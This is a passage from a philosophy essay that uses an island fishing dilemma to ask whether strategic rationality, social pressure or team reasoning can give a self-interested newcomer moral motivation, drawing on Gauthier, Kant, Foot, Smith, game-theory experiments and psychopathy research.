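These figures support Hobbes more than they may seem to. People who deal with each other every day and expect to continue may well have a weight of 0.99, in which case a detection chance of just over 1% is enough to keep the newcomer honest. But this depends on the penalty lasting forever. If the neighbour goes back to cooperating after a week, she needs to expect him to notice about 15% of the time to stay honest.

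There are good reasons to forgive after a week. The neighbour also loses 2 a day while he punishes her, and he may have miscounted her fish. Strict strategies do badly when players make mistakes. Two players who each copy the other's last move will cooperate indefinitely if neither ever slips, but with even a small rate of error they average 2.25 a round over a long game, no better than if they had chosen at random. Game theorists commonly hold that players who can't avoid occasional mistakes have to be more forgiving. But a society that forgives honest mistakes also helps a knave who can pass off his cheating as one.

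### Bad arrangements can last too

If *d* is high enough, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game. But so is constant defection, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. The folk theorem implies, roughly, that almost any pattern of conduct can be an equilibrium if players are patient enough and each gets more on average than he could guarantee himself. In this game, a player can guarantee himself 1 by always defecting.

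Suppose A takes thirty fish on three days out of five while B always stops at twenty. A averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2. If any departure from this pattern would lead to permanent mutual defection, a patient B will put up with it, because 1.2 is better than the 1 that B would get from mutual defection. Patience and fear of retaliation can therefore sustain a lopsided bargain as well as a fair one, whichever of the many equilibria rational agents would choose.

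The same can happen when rewards rather than punishments support a norm. In *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022), Mohammad Salahshour modeled individuals who play a prisoner's dilemma and then a second game, in which they can take into account what an opponent did in the first. This doesn't help if the second game is another prisoner's dilemma, since each player does better by defecting whatever the opponent's record. But if the second game is like two drivers having to clear a snowdrift, where each would rather let the other shovel, individuals can come to give way to those who cooperated earlier. This better treatment can make up for what cooperators lost by cooperating.

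Whether such a norm can evolve in the model depends on how much the cooperator gives up, not on how much anyone else benefits. Salahshour concludes that harmful norms can evolve in the same way, including ones that bring the group no benefit. The islanders could as easily reward people for sitting through a pointless daily ceremony as for respecting the catch limit. The model describes strategies that spread when they succeed, so its results don't show what a reasoning agent would conclude. But they suggest that a rule's being useful to the person who obeys it is poor evidence that the rule is good.

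### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

None of this changes the one-shot game. Panchekha, who argued that rational agents ruin one another in such games, wrote that he knew of no moral theory with game-theoretic roots and asked readers to send him one. The philosopher David Gauthier had offered one in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In chapter 6, he tries to answer the Foole without relying on later punishment.

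Gauthier asks which disposition a rational person would choose to have before facing any particular choice. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever brings her the most utility, given what she expects from others. A constrained maximiser is willing to give up some utility to do her part in an arrangement that is fair and leaves no mutual gain unused, provided she expects the others to do theirs. Each party gives up some share of what it could have hoped to gain from cooperating, and an arrangement is fair, in Gauthier's technical sense, if the largest such share is as small as possible. In the symmetrical fishing game, this means both stop at twenty.

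If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, it would clearly be better to be a constrained maximiser. Two constrained maximisers would recognise each other, cooperate, and get 3 each. A straightforward maximiser would get 1 from every encounter, because constrained maximisers would recognise her and defect. Stephen Darwall describes this as Gauthier's reason for thinking that the usual theory of rationality is self-defeating. People who always maximise often do worse by their own standards, because others won't make agreements with them.

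People can't read each other this well, and Gauthier assumes only that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits her. In all other encounters, both players defect.

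| | Meets a constrained maximiser (chance *r*) | Meets a straightforward maximiser (chance 1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| A constrained maximiser gets | 3 with chance *p*, otherwise 1 | 0 with chance *q*, otherwise 1 |
| A straightforward maximiser gets | 5 with chance *q*, otherwise 1 | 1 |

Everyone starts from a baseline of 1. A constrained maximiser gains 2 when she cooperates successfully and loses 1 when someone exploits her, so she can expect 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gains 4 whenever she exploits someone, so she can expect 1 + 4*rq*. The constrained disposition is better if 2*rp* is greater than 4*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by 2*rq* gives

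*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

*p* has to be more than 2.5 times *q* if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times *q* if only a tenth is. The last two columns of the next table show what each type can expect if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4.

| Share constrained (*r*) | Ratio *p*/*q* needed | Constrained maximiser expects | Straightforward maximiser expects |
|---|---|---|---|
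| 0.9 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

The newcomer needs good judgement about whom to trust. If she trusts everybody, *p* and *q* are both 1, and a ratio of 1 is never enough, however honest the population. Her choice also depends heavily on who the others are. With these values of *p* and *q*, she should become a constrained maximiser if more than a fifth of the islanders already are, and stay a straightforward one if fewer are. The outcome of evolutionary simulations similarly depends on the starting population. In 1992, the evolutionary game theorists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran a series in which players responded only to their opponent's last move. Most runs led irreversibly to constant defection. Cooperation took over only when one of the starting strategies was very close to copying the opponent's last move.

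Maarten Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) raises a related problem. Franssen first improves Gauthier's calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, which the table above leaves out. This happens when one constrained maximiser trusts another who has misjudged her and defects. But he argues that even the improved version may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, because the calculation treats the others' dispositions as fixed. If they are all rational too, each will choose a disposition based on what the others will choose, and *r* will depend on the choices it was supposed to guide. This is a serious problem for the claim that a society made up entirely of rational agents would reason its way to cooperation, but not much of one for the newcomer, because the islanders had their habits long before she arrived.

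Derek Parfit (2001) points out that it would be better still to appear trustworthy without being so. Such people would have access to the same agreements and could break them whenever that benefited them. Gauthier replies that people are too translucent for this, because they would sometimes fail to hide their intentions while negotiating. That is presumably true of most people, but some are better liars than others. Suppose that nearly everyone is constrained and *p* is 0.8. An honest person can then expect about 2.6. An impostor can expect only 1.8 if she fools 20% of her partners, but 3.4 if she fools 60%, and she breaks even with the honest person at 40%. So Gauthier's reason for being trustworthy is strong for bad liars and weak or non-existent for very good ones.

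### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson tested Gauthier's idea by writing agents as computer programs that played against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program can contain lines that let other programs read and run it, so they can inspect its disposition in a way that no one can ever inspect a person's.

A constrained maximiser is supposed to cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return. When two programs that follow this rule meet, each has to work out what the other will do before it can move, so they may loop forever. Danielson wrote an approximation that cooperates with copies of itself, but it still can't move against some other programs.

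His constrained maximiser did well against a range of opponents, but a program he called a reciprocal cooperator did at least as well against all the familiar ones and better against some. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. The table gives the payoffs to the program at the start of each row.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
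|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximiser | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the four types were equally common, the averages would be 1.5 for the program that always cooperates, 2 for the one that always defects, 2.5 for the constrained maximiser, and 3 for the reciprocal cooperator. The reciprocal cooperator does better than the constrained maximiser only because it exploits players who cooperate unconditionally.

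This result is awkward for anyone who hopes strategic skill will lead to morality. On the island, a reciprocal cooperator would keep to the catch limit with neighbours who might retaliate, but would rob the one neighbour who never retaliates. Gauthier's constrained maximiser wouldn't rob that neighbour, which is to her credit, but she does worse as a result. The ranking could differ in other populations, and if nobody cooperates unconditionally, the two types do equally well. But even then, the constrained maximiser has no advantage over an agent that would exploit the defenceless if it met any.

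### Is it rational to follow through?

Unlike Danielson's programs, people can reconsider. Suppose the newcomer has become a constrained maximiser, and her neighbour has seen this, trusted her and stopped at twenty fish. She has already had the benefit of his trust. It is now foggy, so nobody would ever know if she took thirty, which would gain her 2 more. It may have been rational for her to become the sort of person who stops at twenty, but that doesn't seem to make it rational to stop at twenty now.

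The game theorist Ken Binmore was among the critics who thought Gauthier had broken the rules of game theory. Robert Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, cites Binmore's 1993 work for this charge of inconsistency but thinks it is mistaken, because it depends on what payoffs mean. If payoffs record what a player would choose in the game itself, by definition she can't knowingly turn down 5 for 3. Sugden instead defines them by what she would choose if no other rational agents were involved. On that definition, a payoff of 5 means she prefers that outcome to one worth 3, which leaves open what she should choose when the result also depends on someone else.

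I think Sugden's answer is enough to clear Gauthier of contradicting himself.

 It doesn't show that he is right about the foggy night.

In *Two Gauthiers?*, Duncan MacIntosh sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility achievable in practice. Second, once someone has acquired it, it is rational for her to act morally towards people who share it. Critics mostly attack the second step. Someone offered a fortune to believe that the moon is hollow has an excellent reason to acquire the belief, but the money isn't evidence that the belief is true. Similarly, the rewards of being trustworthy are a reason to become trustworthy, but it takes a further argument to show that they also make each trustworthy act rational.

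Gauthier replies by changing the test for whether an act is rational. An act is usually considered rational if it does best for the agent at the time. Gauthier instead considers it rational if it comes from the disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have. As Parfit explains, this means it can be rational to keep a promise even when the person knows that doing so will be worse for her. Gauthier's defence, as Darwall describes it, is that an agent who insists on judging each act separately does worse in her own terms than one who doesn't, so it is odd to treat her standard as the rational one.

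But the new test also covers dispositions that nobody would call moral. Suppose the newcomer benefits from being disposed to burn every boat on the island, including her own, unless the others give her a daily share of their catch. The islanders can see that she means it, so they are likely to comply. If one day they refuse, Gauthier's test as just stated implies that burning the boats is rational, though she gains nothing and may starve. Most people would say it was rational to make the threat but mad to carry it out. It is hard to see why keeping a promise that no longer benefits her should be different, unless keeping promises has some value apart from the payoffs.

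It is also unclear what acquiring a disposition involves. If the disposition is a mechanism she can't switch off, it explains why she stops at twenty but doesn't make stopping rational, any more than chains made it rational for Mackie's soldiers to stay at their posts. If it is a change in what she wants, so that she now cares about keeping faith, then stopping at twenty serves her new ends, but she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* calls the choice of a constraining disposition the most sceptically received part of Gauthier's programme, and notes that he doesn't specify a mechanism for it. Hume had already seen the practical difficulty of acquiring such a disposition, observing that people who fail in their duty to society would usually be glad to be generous and humane but don't feel that they are.

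Sugden suggests that constrained maximisation is best understood as a form of team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?" This reading may be the most promising defence of Gauthier, but it replaces strategic rationality with something closer to collective rationality, which must itself be justified.

Strategic rationality alone therefore gives the newcomer a reason to keep the catch limit with people who keep it too, as long as they are reasonably likely to notice a breach and she will need their cooperation later. In a small community where people remember breaches, these conditions hold for most of her life, and she may be as reliable as anyone on the island. But she has no such reason on a foggy night just before she leaves for good, or with a neighbour whose goodwill she will never need.

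## Can social pressure produce moral motivation?

Suppose the newcomer has fished the lagoon for ten years and has never taken more than twenty fish in a day. Her neighbours counted her catch at first, and by the time they stopped, she had a good reputation that she didn't want to lose. Her conduct has improved by the island's standards. But someone who cared only about her reputation could have the same record, so we can't tell from it whether the newcomer's moral beliefs or final ends have changed too.

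Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper with a similar record. Where there is a lot of trade, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as an adult can. Kant thinks this honest service gives us no reason to believe that he acts from duty, since his own advantage requires fair prices. Nor can we assume that he loves his customers too much to favour one over another.

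Kant tells motives apart by imagining some of them taken away. He describes a philanthropist who enjoys making others happy until his own sorrows leave him unable to feel for anyone. If the man still helps people, but now only because it is his duty, Kant holds that his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. The same method separates three possible newcomers, if we assume that each has only one motive for keeping to the catch limit.

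| Her motive | Neighbours can count her fish | Fog | Fog, after she has come to dislike the islanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own advantage | Stops at twenty | Takes thirty | Takes thirty |
| Affection for the islanders | Stops at twenty | Stops at twenty | Takes thirty |
| Belief that it is her duty | Stops at twenty | Stops at twenty | Stops at twenty |

Kant would give moral credit only to the third newcomer, which many people find too harsh on the second. The first has changed only her conduct, but the second has come to want her neighbours to eat as a final end, whether or not it benefits her. The third has acquired a moral belief and acts on it.

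Kant also distinguishes asking whether a lying promise is prudent from asking whether it is right. Honesty is often prudent, because a liar can lose more through lost trust than she gains from the lie. But someone who is honest for this reason must first consider how the lie would affect her, and sometimes it would benefit her. The newcomer's game-theoretic reason to cooperate was of this kind, since it depended on how likely her neighbour was to notice and how much she cared about the future.

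### Advantage as the wrong kind of answer

In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), the philosopher H. A. Prichard raises a related objection to arguments for being moral. He imagines someone who has begun to find his duties irksome and wants proof that he really has to do them. According to Prichard, philosophers from Plato to Mill essentially tried to convince this person that acting morally would make him happy. Prichard replies that even a successful argument of this kind only makes the person want to keep his engagements, without restoring his sense that he ought to keep them.

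Prichard thinks that people can do what they ought to do even when they act from self-interest. Someone who pays his bills because he fears the county court has done what he ought to do, though not in the spirit in which he ought to do it. Similarly, an islander who stops at twenty because she fears exile has done her duty, if stopping is a duty, and her motive makes no difference to the lagoon.

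A defender of premise 4 might appeal to the islanders' good instead of the newcomer's own, since the limit keeps everyone fed. Prichard thinks this fails too, because getting from "this would be good" to "I ought to do it" takes a further step. He adds that our sense that we ought to pay a debt doesn't come from noticing how much comfort the money will bring the creditor.

His own view is that we grasp obligations directly, much as we grasp that a three-sided figure must have three angles. We may need to learn some facts first. Someone may see no reason to give a man a present until he remembers that the man once did him a kindness. But once he has all the facts, he needs no further proof of the obligation. Life on the island could supply the newcomer with such facts, since people there have lent her nets and trusted her word.

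Prichard's comparison with geometry doesn't help much with someone who knows all these facts and still sees no obligation. A person who denied that triangles have three angles would soon make mistakes about other shapes, but the newcomer can reason well about nets, debts and trust without concluding that she ought to do anything. Prichard can say that she is missing something, but he can't offer her an argument, because he thinks it is a mistake to look for one.

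### Would knowing the rules move an amoralist?

Suppose, then, that the newcomer is an amoralist who knows exactly what the island requires. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), argued that her reasons for acting depend on her "subjective motivational set". In his later wording, she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from this set to doing it. This view is internalism about reasons, which differs from internalism about motivation, the view that moral judgements motivate.

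Williams includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation in the set, as well as desires, and he counts imagination as part of deliberation. The newcomer may be fond of the old woman who taught her to mend nets. If picturing that woman's winter without fish would make her want to stop at twenty, she already has a reason to stop, even if she has never pictured it. But if nothing in her set could motivate her to keep the limit, she has no reason to keep it, though her neighbours may still be right to call her selfish or cruel.

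*Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) connects Williams's view with his later interest in how people can imagine an outlook from the inside without endorsing it. The newcomer could do this with the island's morality. After ten years, she might know exactly how the limit feels to someone who reveres it, and even be able to predict which new rules would shock the islanders, without revering anything herself.

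In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot argues more directly against premise 4. A hypothetical imperative, in Kant's terminology, tells someone what to do because she wants something or because it is in her interest. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train and then learn that he isn't going home after all, we usually take the advice back, but we don't take back a moral "should" when we learn that someone doesn't care. Kant's followers see this as a sign that moral judgements are categorical imperatives, which give everyone reasons to act regardless of what they want.

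Foot points out that etiquette works the same way. The rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to those who think it is nonsense. Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't apologise on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet few people think that etiquette or club rules automatically give everyone a reason to obey. So the fact that a "should" applies to the newcomer whatever she wants doesn't show that she has a reason to do what it requires.

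Foot suspected that the special force people feel in morality comes partly from how strictly they are taught it. Someone can feel that he has to do something when nothing compels him, just as he can feel that he is falling when he isn't moving downward. She concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He needn't be irrational either, because irrational actions defeat a person's own purposes and immoral ones often don't.

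If Foot is right, the social regulation thesis makes premise 4 harder to defend. The more morality resembles a set of rules that a society enforces, the more easily the newcomer can treat it the way a club member who is about to leave treats the club's rules. She can even agree that she "ought" to care about her neighbours, since society uses that word to state its demands, and still deny that this gives her any reason to care.

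Foot thought that people can have moral motives other than self-interest even if we reject categorical imperatives. A person can want other people's good for its own sake, love truth and liberty, or want to live openly with her neighbours. Foot agreed with Kant that a shopkeeper who is honest only because it pays lacks the virtue of honesty, but she thought he had overlooked how different a caring person is from the shopkeeper. Honesty may happen to further a man's career, but it is no accident that charitable acts further the good of others.

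An obvious worry is that people might stop caring. Foot answered with the siege of Leningrad, where the citizens weren't troubled by the thought that only their shared devotion to the city protected them from the German army. She suggested that moral people might think of themselves as volunteers in the same way. According to *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020), she later abandoned this position. It also offers little to someone who wants to persuade the newcomer to be moral by argument, since a volunteer has to care about the cause already.

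Smith thinks moral judgement has more power than this. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he defends a "practicality requirement": someone who judges an act right for her is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. As the philosopher Chris Zarpentine explains, Smith holds that to judge an act right is to judge that one would want to do it if one were fully rational. A person who makes this judgement but feels no motivation is therefore failing by her own standards. This requirement is weaker than the internalism defined earlier, because it allows for people whose weakness of will or depression prevents them from being motivated.

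*Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* sets out Smith's argument for internalism, which starts from the claim that a good and strong-willed person who changes her judgement about what is right will become motivated to act on the new judgement. For example, an islander might think every boat should have the same limit until a neighbour persuades her that larger families should get more. If she is a good person, she will now want to follow the new rule. Smith argues that externalists can explain this only by saying that she has a basic desire to do whatever is right. He calls such a desire a fetish, because good people want the children to eat and don't want it merely because feeding them is right.

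In *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997), Hallvard Lillehammer replies that a concern to do what is right needn't be a fetish, and that caring directly about particular right things isn't always better. The newcomer who has come to dislike her neighbours seems to be an example, because a concern to do right may be all that keeps her within the limit. Lillehammer adds that externalists can explain the good person's reliability without appealing to a basic desire to do right. They could say, for example, that good people tend to acquire new concerns when their judgements change.

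Lillehammer's reply seems strong enough to leave the question open. But even if Smith is right, his conclusion applies only to someone who has judged that taking thirty fish is wrong. The amoralist who knows only that the islanders forbid it hasn't made that judgement, so she can be unmoved without being irrational. Williams, Foot and Smith therefore agree that knowing what her society requires won't move her by itself. She also needs either something she already cares about or a further judgement that the requirement is right.

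### Taking away the penalties and the audience

Economists have used something like Kant's method in laboratories, removing penalties or observers to see who still cooperates. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and decided how many to put into a common project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so it cost the contributor 0.6 and gave the other three 1.2 in total. Each player earned 32 if everyone contributed everything, but a lone free rider among three full contributors earned 44.

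The students played six rounds in which they could punish each other and six in which they couldn't. To punish, a player paid 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Nobody met the same person twice, so punishing brought the punisher no later benefit. Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once. In the last round with punishment, about three-quarters of them contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. In the last round without it, about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer, and most contributed nothing.

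When groups began with punishment and then lost it, contributions fell. For many of the students, the penalties had probably changed only their conduct, as a fine would, but that isn't necessarily true of all of them. Some people are willing to contribute as long as others do, and they stop when they see free riders go unpunished. By the last round, such a person looks like a free rider even though she would have preferred to keep cooperating.

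The punishers are also a problem for the hope that strategic rationality alone will keep a society in order. They gave up money to punish strangers they would never meet again. If they had wanted only money, nobody would have punished, and the free riders would have had nothing to fear. In this experiment, then, the social pressure that kept selfish players in line came from people who were not acting purely for gain. Some people also punish those who contribute a lot, so the urge to punish doesn't always support cooperation.

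An audience can affect how people behave even without any penalty. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, studied the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. After the dictators had chosen how to divide $10, the experimenters unexpectedly offered them $9 to leave quietly. If they accepted, the other person would get nothing and would never learn that there had been a game.

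Across two studies, about a third of the dictators took the $9 and left. Someone who wanted only money for herself could have stayed and kept all $10, and someone who also wanted money for the other person could have kept $9 and given away $1. Almost nobody left in a version where the other person would never find out about the game anyway, so the dictators who left were evidently paying a dollar to escape another person's expectations.

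In a follow-up, Tomas Broberg, Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson (2007) asked dictators for the lowest sum they would accept to leave, and the average was 82% of the amount they had to divide. The dictators who leave have clearly learned what others expect of them, and they feel it strongly enough to pay. But they have learned to want to avoid disappointing someone to her face, which is different from wanting her to have the money. All these experiments were short and involved small sums, though, so they can't show what effect ten years of living with the same people would have.

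### How a rule becomes an end

Psychologists and anthropologists say that people have internalised a norm when they follow it as an end in itself, no longer just to avoid trouble. If the newcomer gets a satisfaction worth more than 2 units from keeping to the limit, it works like the islanders' fine, except that it applies every time, even when fog would keep her from being caught.

A society benefits if its members penalise themselves for breaking its norms, but the members bear the penalty. Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson (2017), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norm Internalization*, asked how the capacity for this could have evolved. They simulated groups whose members could join in collective work and punish free riders. Each individual tried to maximise a mixture of material payoff and normative value. At first, individuals gave no weight to normative value, but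 a tendency to give it weight could arise by mutation and spread.

Norm internalisation spread under a wide range of conditions. Most individuals ended up giving norms an intermediate weight, so they cared about norms but also about what they would lose by following them. In some runs, a small number would make extreme sacrifices for their group however much they stood to lose, and a small number were completely unaffected by norms. Internalisation evolved much more easily when groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Promoting only participation in the work was not effective.

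The model shows how internalisation could have evolved, not how it did. It still suggests that social pressure can produce more than self-interested compliance, because over many generations it can favour individuals who do what the group demands even when nobody is looking. But nobody in the model reasons their way to a new final end. Individuals inherit the weight they give to norms, and maximising their mixture more skilfully doesn't increase that weight.

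### The evidence from psychopaths

Zarpentine argues that some psychopaths live in a society and reason well but lack moral motivation, which would mean that those two things aren't enough to produce it. He relies on a 1995 study in which the psychologist James Blair compared psychopathic and non-psychopathic offenders. Blair described transgressions to them. Some were moral, meaning that they affected another person's rights or welfare, such as hitting someone. Others broke a social convention, such as talking in class. For each one, he asked whether the act was permissible, how serious it was, and whether it would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it.

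Unlike the non-psychopaths, the psychopaths didn't distinguish the two kinds of transgression. Other studies had found that psychopaths react less to signs of distress. Zarpentine infers that psychopaths lack an emotional response rather than a rational capacity. He thinks they treat the moral "should" as a kind of convention, like Foot's amoral man, who sees morality as most people see etiquette.

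Blair's results don't fit that description very well. The psychopaths he studied made the opposite mistake, tending to say that breaches of convention would be wrong even if an authority allowed them. Blair suspected that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, which would make sense for people in custody. He also had only twenty subjects, ten of them psychopaths.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to identify which acts on a list were morally wrong. To discourage them from calling everything wrong, the researchers told them in advance how many of the acts other people had rated as morally wrong. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, although some components of psychopathy and IQ did.

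Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 people from outside the prison system. The three groups gave similar judgements about dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save several. Their paper is titled *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, but the experiment tested only the first half of that claim, and 14 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) later combined the results of many studies and found that psychopathy was weakly correlated with unusual moral judgements. The correlations were below 0.2, so psychopathy accounted for less than 4% of the variation.

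These later results undermine Zarpentine's account of what psychopaths get wrong, but they help his wider argument. If psychopaths judge much as other people do but behave very differently, they look more like amoralists than Blair's subjects did. Internalists can answer that psychopaths make moral judgements only in inverted commas, reporting what others call wrong. Zarpentine thinks it is a commonplace that psychopaths make real moral judgements, but an internalist needn't agree. Aharoni's task can't settle this, because prisoners could do well by predicting other people's ratings. The dispute hardly matters for premise 4, because either way some people understand the rules of their society and don't care about them.

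### Is it irrational not to care?

In the 2013 forum threads, a participant offered sociopaths as a counterexample to the convergence claim, since they can be quite good at accomplishing their goals. PrawnOfFate had already argued that sociopaths have more egocentric bias than other people and so are less rational. Another participant replied that PrawnOfFate was judging rationality by how well it leads to an ethics one already accepts. Someone else thought that unusual egocentric bias described narcissists better, and suggested that everyone stop using the word "rational" for a while.

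In one of its two senses, "egocentric bias" means having false beliefs that flatter oneself. Suppose the newcomer thinks she does half the work of repairing the shared nets when she really does a fifth. This is a mistake by anyone's standard, and a rational person would want to correct it. Once she did, she might grumble less and do more of the repairs. But she might also realise how much she depends on her neighbours' good opinion and take more care to cheat only in fog, when they can't see her.

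It can also mean giving one's own interests more weight than other people's. The newcomer may know exactly how hungry her neighbours will be and still prefer ten more fish for herself. She has no false belief to correct. PrawnOfFate held that rationality includes avoiding arbitrariness, and one could argue that counting her own hunger for more just because it is hers is arbitrary. But she can care more about her own hunger without claiming that it is worse than theirs. Calling this irrational assumes that rationality requires impartiality, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

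Smith's theory faces a subtler version of this difficulty. He thinks fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs, have no relevant false ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes trying to find a systematic justification for their desires. Zarpentine points out that "all the relevant true beliefs" can't include beliefs about what a fully rational person would want, since the theory is meant to explain what that is. A psychopath's desires could therefore be systematic and justified by Smith's test and still differ from everyone else's. Smith replies that someone who ignores what nearly everyone else thinks is intellectually arrogant. This reply is convincing only if there is good reason to expect rational people to agree about what to want.

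A better reason to hesitate before calling psychopaths rational is that the checklist researchers use to identify them scores impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals, as well as callousness. Anyone with a high score is therefore likely to plan badly, and the subjects in these studies had ended up in custody. They are poor examples of the careful, patient knave Hume had in mind. But their bad planning doesn't seem to explain their callousness. Better planning would help a callous person avoid getting caught, but it isn't clear why it would make her kinder.

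PrawnOfFate could also make the weaker claim that most rational minds would converge, which a few exceptions can't refute. But the fact that most people care about others wouldn't prove this claim, because most people share a long evolutionary history and a childhood full of praise and scolding, which could explain their concern without appealing to rationality.

### Being taught an end and reasoning to it

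According to Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, the emotivists of the early twentieth century thought that fundamental moral judgements express desires that are neither rational nor irrational. On their view, argument can correct someone's beliefs about how to get what she wants. But if two people want fundamentally different things, only non-rational persuasion can settle their disagreement, by changing what one of them wants. Smith, borrowing the philosopher W. D. Falk's words, calls this "goading, not guiding". He adds that many philosophers found emotivism incredible after the Second World War, because it seemed to reduce the dispute between the Allies and the Nazis to a difference in desires.

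People who reject emotivism can still use the distinction. The islanders guide the newcomer when they show her that she has misjudged the fish stock. They goad her when they praise her for a modest catch or go quiet when she walks in with a large one. A rough test is whether the same treatment would have worked as well for a bad rule. If she had landed on an island that raided its neighbours, ten years of praise might well have made her proud of raiding, whereas an argument for raiding would have had to convince her even after she thought it through.

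Living on the island also teaches her what a hungry winter is like for people she knows. Prichard thought we need facts of this sort before we can see an obligation, and Williams thought imagination could help us appreciate them. If she comes to care about her neighbours because she understands what they go through, the change in her is partly a matter of learning. But the same knowledge would not move a psychopath, so her caring also seems to depend on some readiness to respond that she had before she arrived.

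In *Habits of Virtue*, Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016) tested the effect of social experience directly by having people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one condition, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another, which is high enough to make cooperation profitable. In the other, the chance was one in eight, which is too low. Everyone then played one-shot games with strangers, where generosity couldn't bring any return. People from the first condition were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness.

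This is about as close as a short experiment can get to the newcomer's ten years, and it supports the claim that social life can make people kinder than their interests require. However, the carry-over may not last beyond the afternoon, and Peysakhovich and Rand found it only among people who tended to rely on rules of thumb. Those who thought more carefully about each game apparently noticed that the incentives had changed, and their earlier experience made no clear difference to how they treated strangers. If that holds outside the laboratory, the newcomer is most likely to acquire a moral motive from her neighbours by picking up their habits without stopping to calculate, and the better she is at strategy, the less likely she is to do so.

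## Is taking the group's point of view a requirement of rationality?

So far the newcomer has decided what to do by predicting what her neighbours will do and choosing her best reply. This leads her to cheat on foggy nights. But in some games best-reply reasoning gives her no answer, even though nobody could gain by cheating. Some economists and philosophers conclude that rational people can also reason as members of a group.

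### Two boats and one net

Occasionally, catching a shoal that passes the island takes two boats with a net between them. One morning the newcomer and a neighbour set out separately, with no way to signal to each other. They will each catch 2 units of fish if both go to the north reef, 1 unit if both go to the south reef, and nothing if they go to different reefs. Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo, and here north is High and south is Low.

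| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It seems obvious that both should choose High, and *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually all players in experiments do. But this answer is hard to reach by best-reply reasoning. If *p* is the chance that the neighbour goes north, the newcomer can expect 2*p* from going north and 1 − *p* from going south, so she should go north if *p* is more than a third. He will go north only if he thinks the chance that she will is more than a third, and she is still trying to decide that. Knowing that the other is rational doesn't help either of them, because both outcomes in which they meet are equilibria, and two rational people who expected each other at the south reef would go there.

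She might assume he is equally likely to choose either reef, since she has no evidence either way. Going north would then be worth 1 to her and going south only a half. Gold and Colman call this a fallacy. If the argument were sound, her neighbour could work it out too and would certainly go north, so she was wrong to put the chance at a half. The north reef does stand out as the better one, but that gives her a reason to go there only if she expects him to act on it.

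Caring about her neighbour's payoff doesn't solve the problem in Hi-Lo either, although caring enough would make her cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In Hi-Lo, the two of them always catch the same amount, so giving his catch a weight of *w* just multiplies every payoff by 1 + *w*. Two perfectly unselfish people would therefore have the same trouble choosing a reef.

### Asking what we should do

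Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold have developed theories of team reasoning to explain what rational players do in Hi-Lo. A team reasoner first asks "What do we want?" and then "What should I do to play my part?" She compares pairs of actions instead of her own two actions. The team does best if both go north, so she goes north. If each player knows that the other reasons like this, they will meet there.

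In the prisoner's dilemma, a team that wants the largest total payoff needs both members to cooperate, since the total is 6 if both do, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. The newcomer stops at twenty fish because that is her part in the best plan, even though taking thirty would be her best reply.

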